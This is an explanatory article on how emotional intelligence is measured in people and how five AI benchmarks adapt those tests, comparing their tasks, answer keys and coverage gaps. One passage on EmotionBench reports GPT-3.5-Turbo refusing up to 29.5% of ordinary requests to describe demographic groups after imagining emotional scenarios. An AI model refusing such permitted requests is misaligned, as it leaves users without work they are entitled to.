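# How psychology-grounded benchmarks for emotional intelligence in AI models are built, and what they miss

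## Emotional intelligence and how psychologists test it

Emotional intelligence (EI) is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, in oneself and in others. Psychologists have studied it under that name since 1990 and have written tests that score people on short problems about faces, feelings and awkward situations. AI researchers have since used these tests, and the theory behind them, to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models. Many of the benchmarks' strengths and weaknesses come from the human tests, as does a long-running dispute over whether questions about emotion have right answers.

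### From the 1990 definition to the four branches

In 1920, Edward Thorndike described "social intelligence" as the ability to understand and manage other people and to act wisely among them. Emotional intelligence (EI) began as part of this concept. In *Emotional intelligence* (1990), the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer described a set of skills for appraising, expressing and regulating emotion, and for using feelings to plan and achieve things. They defined EI as the ability to "monitor one's own and others' feelings and emotions", to tell those feelings apart, and "to use this information to guide one's thinking and actions". The definition assumes that emotions carry information. Fear signals a threat, anger a blocked goal, and sadness a loss, and some people reason about these signals better than others, just as some reason better about words or shapes.

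In 1997, Mayer and Salovey rearranged the skills into four "branches", and most later tests start from this four-branch model. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in their review *Emotional intelligence*, explain it through a young man who visits a friend in hospital after a car accident. Perceiving emotions means identifying them accurately. He sees the worry in the relatives' faces, and notices in himself some fear and a guilty relief at having escaped the accident. Using emotions means letting them help one's thinking. The family's anxiety draws his attention away from himself, and his own fear and relief give him the energy to go and talk to them. Understanding emotions means knowing what feelings mean, how they combine and how they change over time. He works out that the family is in shock, and that shock is a rapid mixture of surprise and sadness. Managing emotions means regulating one's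 own and other people's emotions towards some goal. He steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and offers help.

The model is a rough hierarchy, with perceiving emotions at the bottom and managing them at the top. Using emotions is the branch that fits least well. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues pointed out in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001) that the other three branches involve reasoning about emotions, while this one involves emotions improving reasoning about any subject. Test-makers have had trouble with this branch ever since.

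### Ability, trait and mixed views

Most of the public learned about a different version of emotional intelligence from Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller, *Emotional Intelligence*, which added persistence, zeal, self-control and good character to the early model. Three years later, Goleman wrote that EI explained "nearly 90% of the difference" between star performers and average ones at work, a claim that Mayer and his co-authors have repeatedly called unsupported. Reuven Bar-On's 1997 model combined empathy and emotional self-awareness with assertiveness, self-regard and reality testing. Psychologists call these mixed models because they mix abilities with personality traits. K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham proposed trait EI, which they define as a cluster of dispositions and of people's perceptions of their own emotional lives, rather than as an ability.

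Researchers measure trait EI and the mixed models with questionnaires. *Validity evidence for the Hamburg multiple mini-interview*, a study of medical school applicants, used one in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I can deal effectively with people" on a scale from 1 to 7. *Can emotional intelligence be improved?* includes a sample statement from Bar-On's inventory that is about trying to think of many approaches to a situation and doesn't mention emotion. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, describe questionnaires as measuring typical performance and ability tests as measuring maximal performance. Typical performance is how people usually behave, or think they do, while maximal performance is the best they can do on problems with better and worse answers.

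Scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence (EI) are almost unrelated to people's ratings of their own EI. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada an ability test and 28 self-ratings such as "I manage my emotions well". The correlation between the two scores was −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. Questionnaire scores are more closely related to personality. In figures that Mayer and colleagues collected in 2008, the main trait EI questionnaire correlated −0.70 with neuroticism, while two questionnaires that both set out to measure neuroticism correlated only 0.66 with each other. The ability test in the same comparison had no correlation above 0.28 with any of the five major personality traits. Petrides and Furnham did not think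 such overlap was fatal, because they valued a psychological concept's power to explain far more than its ability to predict something that older scales miss.

Builders of AI benchmarks have mostly taken the ability view because a benchmark needs an answer key, a record of which answer counts as right for each question. A questionnaire about oneself has no such key. If a language model strongly agrees that it can deal effectively with people, its answer doesn't show how well it does so. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five ability tests designed for humans. They argue that researchers can check whether a chatbot's answers agree with accurate reasoning about emotions, whereas whether it can truly convey empathy is open to endless debate. They regard such reasoning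 as a precondition for useful work in healthcare, education or customer service.

### What the ability tests look like

The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test of 2002, or MSCEIT, has dominated the field. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer (2018), in *Emotional Intelligence as an Ability*, describe its eight tasks, two for each branch. For perceiving, people rate how strongly each of five emotions is present in a face, a landscape or a piece of abstract art. For using emotions, they judge which moods help with which mental activities, and match feelings to colours, light and temperatures. The understanding tasks are multiple-choice. In one item, or test question, people choose which of frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue is most likely to become anger when it grows stronger and is joined by a sense of injustice. The best answer is frustration. For managing, people read a short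 story about someone with an emotional problem and rate several responses from very ineffective to very effective. A commercial publisher sells the test and marks it off-site, which has pushed researchers towards free alternatives.

| Test | Items | What the test-taker does | Basis of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT (2002) | 141 | Eight tasks across the four branches, many with rating scales | How many of the public, or of 21 experts, gave the answer |
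| MSCEIT 2 (2025) | 83 scored | Twelve question types, mostly multiple-choice, some with short videos | Eight experts who consulted research and conferred |
| STEU (2008) | 42 | Picks the emotion that a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory |
| STEM (2008) | 44 | Picks the most effective of four actions | Experts |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | Picks the pair of emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion |
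| GECo, regulation | 28 | Picks two of four thoughts to have about one's own trouble | Research on helpful and harmful ways of thinking |
| GECo, management | 20 | Picks one of five actions towards an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management |

Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts wrote two tests that are free for researchers to use. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) covers what people feel and why, and the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) covers what to do next. In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers follow Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* lists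 seven such evaluations, including whether the event suits the person's motives, what caused it and how unexpected it was. Combinations of these evaluations yield 17 emotions. Relief fits Alfonso because something unwelcome has gone away. STEM items ask the test-taker to choose an action. In one, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options are to enjoy himself with friends after hours, concentrate on working well, make an effort to talk to people, or leave the job.

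The stories in the GEMOK-Blends, part of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, are 100 to 140 words long. Each describes a character who feels two emotions, either at once or in succession. In one story, Rachel goes to hear her favourite band, laughs with her friends, feels her heart speed up when her song begins, and closes her eyes, wishing the moment would last. The answer options are closely related pairs of emotions, such as joy with happiness or joy with pride. To choose well, a reader has to combine five kinds of clues: how Rachel evaluates the event, what she feels, what she wants to do, how she looks and sounds, and how her body responds.

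The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) is set in the workplace. It drops the using branch, which its makers considered redundant. *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* explains that the test divides managing into regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's. Two more subtests cover recognising emotions in video clips and understanding them. In one regulation item, the test-taker has finished a big project, but the boss complains about neglected duties. Recalling the client's praise is a helpful thought, and deciding that the boss is always unfair is a harmful one. Choosing two helpful thoughts earns a full point, and choosing one earns half a point. In one management item, a colleague who has just lost his job bursts into tears ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The five options represent avoiding, accommodating, compromising, collaborating and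 competing, and each strategy is correct in exactly four of the 20 items. Someone who always chose the most collaborative reply would therefore score 4 out of 20, so the test guards against rewarding plain niceness better than most tests in this field.

Mayer and colleagues revised the MSCEIT in 2025. The MSCEIT 2 has almost entirely new items, is a third shorter, and adds short videos of faces and picture stories. They replaced most of the rating scales with multiple choice, because some people favor the extremes of a scale and others avoid them, regardless of the emotion they perceive. They also renamed the second branch "Connecting Emotions" and redefined it as relating emotions to things such as bodily sensations and images. The old and new tests correlate at 0.69 after statistical corrections, but the old and new versions of that branch correlate at only 0.29, so MSCEIT scores from before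 and after 2025 do not measure quite the same thing.

### Who decides the right answer

Consensus scoring grades an answer by the proportion of other people who gave it. If 56% of a large sample see moderate happiness in a face, a test-taker who gives the same answer earns 0.56 points. Mayer and his colleagues first defended the method on evolutionary grounds. They argued that if emotional expressions evolved as shared signals, then what most people see in a face is a good guide to what it means.

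Expert scoring can apply the same arithmetic to experts' answers. For the original MSCEIT, 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers answered the questions, each working alone, and an answer that 81% of them chose was worth 0.81. Later test-makers wanted experts to give reasons. MacCann and Roberts took the key of the STEU from a published theory, which lets others inspect the reasoning but ties the test to one school of thought. For the MSCEIT 2, eight psychologists from four continents received manuals of research findings, marked every option, and then discussed their disagreements. They threw out items with no clear answer. The test's makers call this veridical scoring and compare it to how publishers of ordinary intelligence tests settle their keys.

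A test can also take its correct answers from the person who had the feeling, which psychologists call target scoring. In the Emotional Accuracy Test, which Mortillaro and Schlegel describe, people watch four videos in which a young woman talks about an event in her life. They rate her on ten emotions and are scored on how close their ratings are to her own. William Ickes extended the method to conversations. Two people talk, watch a recording and label their own emotions, then watch again and label each other's. His procedure is slow, and no two people take the same test because every pair has a different conversation. The MSCEIT's developers tried target scoring in the 1990s but gave it up, partly because some people report unusual reactions and partly because the method works for only some questions about emotion. For example, a woman who reports that she was sad has no special authority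 on what a friend should have done about it.

### Reliability and construct validity

A test is reliable if people get similar results when they retake it, or if one half of its items agrees with the other half. The original MSCEIT does well on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91 between its two halves and correlations in the high 0.80s between repeated sittings. The MSCEIT 2 scores 0.88 on a related index of how well its items agree with one another. Its Connecting Emotions scale scores only 0.56, and its developers advise against reading much into an individual's score on that scale. The MSCEIT 2 is also less precise at high scores. The average score is 100, and the margin of error is about 9 points either way at a score of 85 but nearly 15 at 130. These tests are better for finding people who struggle with emotions than for ranking people who are very good with them.

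Construct validity, the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability that the test names, is harder to establish. A reliable test can lack it. The 28 self-ratings of 2025 had an internal consistency of 0.95, higher than the ability test's, but were unrelated to how well people solved the problems. Psychologists look for scores that correlate strongly with other tests of the same ability and weakly with tests of other things. The original MSCEIT does better on the second criterion than on the first. Its correlations with other tests of recognising emotions mostly fall between 0 and 0.30, a result that Mayer and colleagues themselves said still needed explaining. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer suggest that the format may partly explain it, since people rate faces in the MSCEIT but choose one label from a list in the other tests.

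### The dispute over ability tests

Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews started the debate about answer keys in 2001. They gave people the MSCEIT's predecessor and scored the answers twice, once with a consensus key and once with an expert key. The general factors extracted from the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.26. If the two keys produce such different results, at least one of them is wrong. They argued that if the consensus key is used, the test may measure conformity, and a writer or artist who finds a new way to express a feeling will lose marks.

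Mayer and colleagues replied the same year that the "experts" for that early test had been two of its own authors. For the MSCEIT, which used the 21 researchers instead and had more than 2,000 test-takers, the two ways of marking correlated at 0.98. They added that someone who correctly understands a passage is not a conformist just because everyone else understands it the same way, and that ordinary intelligence tests also rely on people to judge which answers to a vocabulary question deserve full marks. On artists, they argued that a composer rarely shows creativity by playing off key. In their rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged the better agreement but held that scoring remained a problem.

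They had a point, because agreement between experts and the public shows that the two groups share beliefs, not that the beliefs are true. Mayer and colleagues gave an example themselves. Most people would say that a bully is unhappy with himself, but later research found that bullies tend to think well of themselves. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer give the example of fake smiles. If only a few people can spot one, those few should set the key, but under consensus scoring they lose marks for being right. (Mayer and colleagues thought that the public could probably spot fake smiles too, only less reliably.) An answer that most people give is also an easy one, so a test built from such answers cannot distinguish good test-takers from excellent ones. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer would discard any item on which experts and laypeople agree closely. By that rule, the 0.98 that Mayer and colleagues offered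 in defence of the MSCEIT counts against it. The switch to conferring experts in 2025 was in effect a concession to much of this criticism.

Even with better experts, a short scenario with one correct option omits details that affect which response is best, or leaves the test-taker to guess them. Talking a conflict through is generally sound advice, but it is poor advice for two people who both handle such talks badly. The effective response to unfair treatment by a boss depends on whether the person wants redress now or a good working relationship next year. Keeping a feeling to oneself may prevent a quarrel but harm the person who does it, and cultures differ over when it is wise.

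Another objection is that the tests mostly measure what psychologists could already measure. In 2011, Fiori and John Antonakis found that general intelligence and personality, especially agreeableness, accounted for a substantial part of the differences in MSCEIT scores. Defenders reply that an intelligence ought to overlap with other intelligences. In 2008 they cited a correlation of about 0.35 with verbal intelligence, mostly due to the understanding branch, as a sign that the tests measure something related but new. By 2025 they placed EI among the "broad intelligences" of the standard hierarchical model, beside verbal and spatial ability, where they expect correlations of around 0.60 after correction for measurement error. The correction explains some of the difference between the two figures, but it is still hard to say how much overlap would have counted against their view. *Models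 of Cognitive Ability and Emotion Can Better Inform Contemporary Emotional Intelligence* (2016) supports their main point, that ability tests of EI form a distinct group within cognitive ability.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that ability EI tests improved predictions of job performance only a little once intelligence and personality were known. The improvement was larger in jobs such as customer service, where managing emotions is part of the work.

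The four-branch structure is even less settled. Researchers test it with factor analysis, which looks for clusters of items on which people's results rise and fall together. Several teams found no separate cluster for using emotions in the original MSCEIT, and *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* reports that scholars have come to focus on three branches: perceiving, understanding and regulating. The MSCEIT 2 data give the four-branch model some support. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and the team had set a threshold of 0.92 in advance, four factors scored 0.933 and a single general factor scored 0.870. But three factors, with the Connecting items left out, scored 0.928, and understanding correlated with managing at 0.91, so the two are barely distinguishable. Perceiving correlated with the others at only 0.52 to 0.57, and the test's makers allow that it might be a distinct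 ability. The makers also have a financial interest in the test. Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso disclosed in 2008 that they receive royalties from the MSCEIT, and some of the 2025 authors work for its publisher. The evidence supports a total score from this kind of test better than it supports a profile of strengths and weaknesses across four branches.

The last main objection is that knowing how to respond doesn't guarantee being able to do it. Someone may be able to describe which response would calm a colleague yet fail to produce it when the colleague is shouting. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer think that ability tests capture mainly people's knowledge, while personality, motives and the situation influence how they use it. MacCann and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic by filming the STEM's written scenarios, but the film version predicted outcomes only about as well as the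 MSCEIT's written managing tasks. Defenders of ability tests grant that no intelligence test predicts a single clever act very well, but argue that differences add up over many occasions. Their most direct evidence comes from a study in which judges watched videotapes of people getting acquainted. MSCEIT scores correlated at 0.51 with the judges' ratings of social competence and at 0.53 with their ratings of how well a person worked with others, but only for the men.

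## Choosing a psychological model and turning it into tasks

The builder of a benchmark for emotional intelligence splits a definition of it into abilities and finds a task for each that a model can answer and a grader can mark. To test understanding of emotions, for example, the builder can present a story and ask what one character feels. To test managing emotions, the builder can ask the model to pick one of four things to say to that character or to write its own message to her. A model may do well at picking and badly at writing, so the choice of task, made before anyone writes an item, largely determines what the final score can mean.

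Five benchmarks published between 2024 and 2026 differ widely in how they choose a psychological model and turn it into tasks. EmoBench, FACET and AttuneBench reword the four-branch model for text. EmotionBench starts from a theory of what causes emotions, and EmoBench-M groups existing video collections under psychological headings.

### Rewording the four branches

In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for common ground among rival definitions of emotional intelligence by comparing Mayer and Salovey's ability view, the mixed models of Goleman and Bar-On, and a 2018 account of artificial emotional intelligence. They concluded that all of them reduce to understanding emotions accurately and applying that understanding to achieve a goal. Understanding includes perceiving, identifying and monitoring emotions, and application includes managing them and using them to aid thinking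 and decisions.

EmoBench therefore groups perceiving with understanding, and using with managing. The MSCEIT 2 data, published a year later, suggest that this grouping is odd, because it merges two branches that are distinct in people's scores and separates two that are hardly distinguishable. Models' abilities may be structured differently from people's.

Sabour and colleagues then divided understanding into four categories. "Complex emotions" covers feelings that change, mix or are expressed in unexpected ways. In one example, Jamie drops his ice cream after a day of bad luck and starts laughing hysterically, and the right answer is frustration, not amusement. "Personal beliefs and experiences" covers what an event means to the person it happens to. Losing a T-shirt matters little if its owner wanted to throw it out, but is devastating if it was a gift from a dead relative. "Emotional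 cues" covers signs such as a sigh or a reddening face, described in text. "Perspective taking" comes from tests that psychologists have used to study autism. These tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and feel. In one example, someone tells a friend that he passed with flying colours, though he failed and only the speaker has seen the grade. The friend feels excited because he doesn't know he failed.

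For application, the team drew on the STEM, a test in which people pick the most effective of four actions. They crossed two types of relationship (personal or social) with two owners of the problem (the main character or someone else) and two types of solution (something to do or something to say), and wrote 25 questions for each of the eight combinations. The grid ensures a variety of situations, but it doesn't separate using emotions from managing them. For example, when a relative asks for money and the main character is also short of it, a good answer may use feelings to think more clearly, soothe the relative, or just be sensible about money, and it gets the same score in each case.

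In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) say their benchmark, FACET, is based on the four-branch model, but they group its ten tasks under three other headings: perception, cognition and interaction.

One perception task is to recognise apparent emotions, which a speaker more or less states, and the other is to recognise hidden emotions, which are masked by sarcasm or politeness. In one hidden-emotion item, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and his ex are chatting very happily and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The model has to choose dissatisfaction or anger from a list of 62 emotions.

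Under cognition, the emotion prediction task describes a situation with no sign of what anyone feels and asks the model to predict the emotion. In one item, 18-year-old Lucy comes home to find her brother's classmates laughing at a video of her at age ten, performing a princess show in a bedsheet. The model should predict shame or embarrassment. Lv and colleagues trace this task to theory of mind. They trace social adequacy to the psychologist Robert Sternberg's idea of practical intelligence, or "street smarts", and crisis recognition to a method that clinicians use to assess suicide risk. In a crisis item, the model weighs warning signs against protective ones, such as a troubled boy recently inviting classmates to play basketball, and assigns one of five levels of risk.

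In the five interaction tasks, the model writes a reply to someone in distress. Drawing on counselling and psychotherapy research, Lv and colleagues define a good reply as one that matches the person's tone, conveys an understanding of exactly what hurt, helps the person explore the feeling, helps them cope with it, and sounds natural. In their example for coping, which they call emotion regulation, a user's father needs risky heart surgery, and the user hates himself for not being more decisive. Sensible general advice about gathering information counts as a weak reply. A strong one presents his hesitation as a sign of love for his father and focuses on a single next step, working out what to ask the doctor.

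This is the fullest treatment of managing other people's emotions in any of the five benchmarks, and little of it comes from Mayer and Salovey. Their model includes helping others to regulate their feelings but offers little guidance on how to do it in a conversation, so Lv and colleagues had good reason to look elsewhere. As a result, some of the tasks measure skills that psychologists study under other names. In one social adequacy item, a best man has seen the groom misbehave at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him the day before the wedding whether he noticed anything unusual. The answer scored as correct is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she has serious doubts. That may be prudent, but choosing it takes tact and worldly judgement at least as much as knowledge of emotions.

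*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four branches and links each to a kind of annotation. Eleven participants held and annotated 200 conversations with chatbots, and the models being tested try to predict the annotations. For perceiving, a model predicts the tags participants used to mark shifts in their mood. For understanding, it predicts how they rated 20 feelings after the conversation. For "facilitating thought", another name for the using branch, it answers yes/no questions about the chatbot's replies. For managing, it drafts its own reply and predicts how the participant ranked three others.

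Lubrano and colleagues describe this mapping as pragmatic, and parts of it are loose. In an appendix, they spread the same yes/no questions across all four branches. Fourteen come under facilitating thought, including whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question, made a moral judgement or introduced a new topic, none of which has much to do with emotions aiding thought. Whether a reply sounded too formal or clinical comes under understanding emotion. The team had used a fifth group, "cognitive framing", when training participants, and later divided its five questions among the branches. Another team could easily have divided them differently. The looseness does little harm to the individual measures, because what a participant felt and wanted is worth predicting whichever branch it comes under. But it is unwise to read the yes/no answers as scores for facilitating thought.

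### Starting from what causes an emotion

Under appraisal theory, the source of the STEU's answer key, someone who sees a public speech as a threat feels anxious beforehand, while someone who sees it as a chance to share ideas feels eager. In *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues based EmotionBench on research in this tradition. They searched more than 100 papers for situations that provoke eight negative emotions: anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. They rejected papers whose descriptions were vague or applied only to one group, such as doctors and nurses, and kept 18. From these they took 428 situations and sorted them into 36 factors, or types of cause. The factors for anger include blame, bullying and other people's driving, and those for depression include winter, the death of a loved one and the end of a romance.

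In the test, a model first rates its current mood on the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), the list of 20 feelings that AttuneBench's participants also used. Ten of the feelings are positive and ten negative, and each is rated from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative scores each range from 10 to 50. The model then reads a situation, such as a boy deliberately kicking a ball at you while everybody laughs, and is told to imagine itself as the protagonist. Finally, it fills in the schedule again, and the researchers record the change. They also collected 1,266 responses from people who went through the same steps, with at least seven people for each situation they used.

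| | Positive score at the start | Average change | Negative score at the start | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 47.7 | −21.5 | 25.9 | +11.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 41.0 | −7.8 | 22.7 | +7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |

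The scores of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, mostly moved in the same direction as people's, but by different amounts. GPT-4's initial scores were close to the best mood the schedule allows, and its positive score then fell more than five times as far as people's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's positive score fell, but its negative score did not rise on average. When Huang and colleagues replaced one situation per factor with a pleasant or neutral counterpart (keeping every promise to your children instead of breaking them), GPT-3.5-Turbo's positive score was 14.3 points higher and its negative score 10.4 points lower, so it wasn't just responding negatively to every situation. In one situation, you have paid $1,150 for a laptop and an acquaintance mentions getting the same one for $650. People felt worse, but the GPT and LLaMA models reported fewer negative feelings than before, which Huang and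 colleagues interpreted as pleasure in the acquaintance's good luck.

A good result is harder to define. Huang and colleagues want models to respond to situations with fitting emotions and to be emotionally robust when those emotions are negative. These aims conflict because a model whose ratings never moved would be perfectly robust but unresponsive, and a model that copied people exactly would also copy their irritability. The team singled out Text-Davinci-003 as low in robustness because its ratings fluctuated so much, but GPT-4's fluctuated more on both halves of the schedule. Nobody has set a target for how far a model's mood ratings should move, so the human average serves as the standard by default.

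Huang and colleagues also tried eight questionnaires that approach emotions less directly. After reading a situation meant to cause anger, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated statements such as one about sometimes being unable to control the urge to hit someone. Only its score for depression changed significantly, and the team concluded that the model couldn't connect one situation with another that arouses the same emotion. The evidence for this is weak, because several of these questionnaires measure lasting tendencies. A person who has just imagined a classmate contradicting them has no obvious reason to report a stronger urge to hit people. The human participants filled in only the PANAS, so there are no human scores on these questionnaires to compare with the model's.

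In a last experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether imagining emotional situations changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour. They asked it to describe twenty demographic groups, and it refused none of the requests when it had not imagined a situation first. It refused 29.5% after imagining negative situations and 12.5% after imagining positive or neutral ones. They treated a refusal as a sign that the model was about to produce something toxic, and inferred that its emotional state affects its behaviour. But refusals also rose after positive or neutral situations, which suggests that an unusual preamble was enough to cause some of them.

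Sabour and colleagues rule out self-report for language models, but EmotionBench consists of self-report. It makes more sense as a test of knowledge, because a model that imagines itself as the protagonist is in effect predicting how a person in that position would feel. Comparing its answers with real people's ratings is a fair check on that prediction. Read this way, EmotionBench tests part of the understanding branch. But it captures little of appraisal theory, which explains why two people feel differently about the same event, because it compares each model with people's average response and doesn't vary how the protagonist sees the event. EmoBench's T-shirt example comes closer to the theory, since the loss stays the same and only its meaning to the owner changes.

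### Theory first or datasets first

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take in video and sound. It cites Salovey and Mayer's 1990 definition of emotional intelligence and arranges thirteen tasks in three levels. In the first, foundational emotion recognition, the model names the emotion or attitude in a song, a speech, an opinion video or a comment on the stock market. In the second, conversational emotion understanding, it does the same for dialogues and presentations, where feelings shift and depend on context, and in one task it also infers the speaker's intention. In the third, socially complex emotion analysis, it detects humour, detects sarcasm and explains why people laughed.

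Hu and colleagues compare their benchmark, EmoBench-M, with ten others in a table that has a column headed "Psych-based?". EmotionBench, EmoBench and EmoBench-M get a tick, and the other eight get a cross. One of those eight is MC-EIU, a collection of video conversations labelled with emotions and intentions. But EmoBench-M takes its own task on emotion and intention from MC-EIU, so Hu and colleagues classify the same material as psychology-based only when it appears in their benchmark, under the heading of conversational emotion understanding.

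Hu and colleagues took all thirteen tasks from existing datasets, and most belong to families of tasks that computer scientists had worked on for years. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists sentiment analysis, emotion recognition in conversation and sarcasm detection among the traditional tasks of affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise and simulate emotions. It groups sarcasm detection with toxicity detection, as analysis of subjective text, while Hu and colleagues group it with humour, as socially complex emotion. Both groupings are reasonable, and the choice between them doesn't change what the model has to do.

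A psychological theory is useful to a benchmark when it leads the builders to write items they would not otherwise have written, or to leave out data they already had. EmoBench's categories did this. Sabour and colleagues objected that a model could succeed on emotion datasets such as MELD, a set of labelled conversations that also supplies one of EmoBench-M's tasks, by matching frequent patterns such as loss with sadness. The categories required them to write scenarios in which the usual pattern fails. Theory also shaped FACET in this way, although the most influential theories were about counselling, suicide risk and practical intelligence. EmotionBench is an intermediate case because it used existing situations, but took them from psychologists' studies of what provokes each emotion. AttuneBench's mood ratings come from an established psychological instrument, but the team partly assigned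 the branches of its yes/no questions afterwards.

The 1990 definition of emotional intelligence doesn't call for EmoBench-M's task on stock-market comments, which was most likely included because a dataset was available. Reusing datasets is understandable, since new footage of people talking, singing and joking is far harder to produce than new paragraphs. Hu and colleagues' levels also put the tasks in a sensible order, from plain expression to meaning that depends on social context. This order is useful for organising results, but it doesn't show that the thirteen tasks together cover emotional intelligence.

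### Which branches go untested

The five benchmarks leave many gaps in their coverage of the four branches. Only Lubrano and colleagues specify which part of their benchmark belongs to which branch. The other placements below are based on what the model has to do in each task.

| Benchmark | Perceiving | Using to aid thought | Understanding | Managing others' emotions | Managing one's own emotions |
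|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench | Cues that the text describes in words | No separate task; part of "application" | Complex emotions, beliefs and experiences, perspective taking | Dilemmas about someone else's problem | Dilemmas about the main character's own problem |
| EmoBench-M | All five recognition tasks and most conversation tasks | None | Intention, humour, sarcasm and laughter, in part | None | None |
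| FACET | Apparent and hidden emotions | None | Emotion prediction; crisis recognition in part | Five interaction tasks; social adequacy in part | None |
| AttuneBench | Mood-shift tags | Yes/no questions about replies, loosely | Mood ratings after the conversation | Drafting a reply and ranking three others | None |
| EmotionBench | None | None | Mood ratings after an imagined situation | None | Size of the mood change, with no agreed target |

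Understanding is the only branch that all five cover. The text benchmarks test only a limited form of perceiving, although that branch looks well covered too. When a scenario mentions that someone sighed, its writer has already noticed the sigh and judged it important, so the model only has to interpret it.

The gap is widest in EmoBench-M. Hu and colleagues include regulating and applying emotions in their definition of emotional intelligence, and responding to emotions in their description of the third level. But twelve of their thirteen tasks are classification, and the other is explaining laughter. A model could get full marks on all of them without being able to respond appropriately to the person in the video.

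The benchmarks almost entirely leave out the use of emotions to aid thought. Lv and colleagues list "facilitation" among the abilities that FACET covers, but no task corresponds to it. AttuneBench comes closest to testing this branch, but it changes the definition. In the original model, a person's own fear or cheerfulness helps that person think. In the definition that Lubrano and colleagues gave their participants, the chatbot takes the human's emotional state into account while it reasons and writes. That is reasonable to want from a chatbot, but hard to distinguish from understanding the user and replying well. The builders could have cited the GECo, the workplace test, as a precedent for dropping the branch. Instead, Lv and colleagues, like Sabour and colleagues, say their benchmarks include it.

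It is unclear what managing one's own emotions would mean for a language model. In half of EmoBench's application questions, the problem belongs to the main character, who may be an "I", and the model picks the best course for that character. If a friend teases Peter about losing at video games, for example, a light joke counts as better than a solemn apology. This tests knowledge of how people should handle their emotions, which a model can have without having any emotions itself. EmotionBench measures whether the model's own mood ratings stay steady, but the model gives those ratings after being told to imagine being someone else. A benchmark could instead test behaviour, such as whether a model stays patient and accurate with a user who insults it, but none of the five benchmarks has a task devoted to that.

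### The case for a separate definition

Benchmark builders criticized for departing from Mayer and Salovey's theory reply that human tests rest on assumptions that are untrue of AI models, so machines need their own definition of emotional intelligence. Zhang and colleagues say that existing scales were designed for people and often need human experts to score them, so researchers have written tests specifically for models. In one of these, EQ-Bench, a model predicts how intensely the characters in a dialogue feel each emotion. Lv and colleagues argue that because models lack subjective experience, benchmarks should measure competence that others can observe. Sabour and colleagues define "machine EI" and add that they do not believe language models possess or even simulate emotions.

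There is also a practical argument for a broader definition, and it may be the better one. People mostly encounter a chatbot's emotional intelligence in conversation. In the MSCEIT, people match feelings to colours and temperatures, which users rarely need a chatbot to do. Lv and colleagues' tasks on drawing out a feeling or recognising a crisis are much closer to what chatbots do, so a definition that includes them is more useful than one that excludes them to stay faithful to the psychological model.

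Still, psychologists spent decades finding out what scores on their tests correlate with, and those findings can't be assumed to apply to a benchmark that redefines the abilities and replaces the tasks. EmoBench also divides emotional intelligence into two abilities, FACET into three and AttuneBench into four, so two benchmarks may rank the same models differently simply because their builders meant different things by the term. And a team that writes both the definition and the tasks will be tempted to define emotional intelligence as whatever it can test.

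The case for a separate definition is strongest where the human one presupposes feelings, as it does for managing one's own emotions, and much weaker for other abilities. A text model can say which mood helps with which kind of mental work, as people do when they take the MSCEIT, and a video model can choose among replies to an upset speaker, so benchmark builders who leave out such items do so by choice.

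## Writing text questions and fixing the right answers

After choosing the tasks for a text benchmark, its builders write the scenarios and decide which answers count as right. For EmoBench, Sabour and colleagues chose one correct option per question. Two benchmarks from 2023 ask for numbers instead. In SECEU, the model divides ten points among four emotions, and the answer key is the average answer of 541 students. In EQ-Bench, the model rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. A computer can mark all three tests consistently because the builders settled on one right option, or one right set of numbers, for situations about which sensible people may disagree.

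### Scenarios that don't give the answer away

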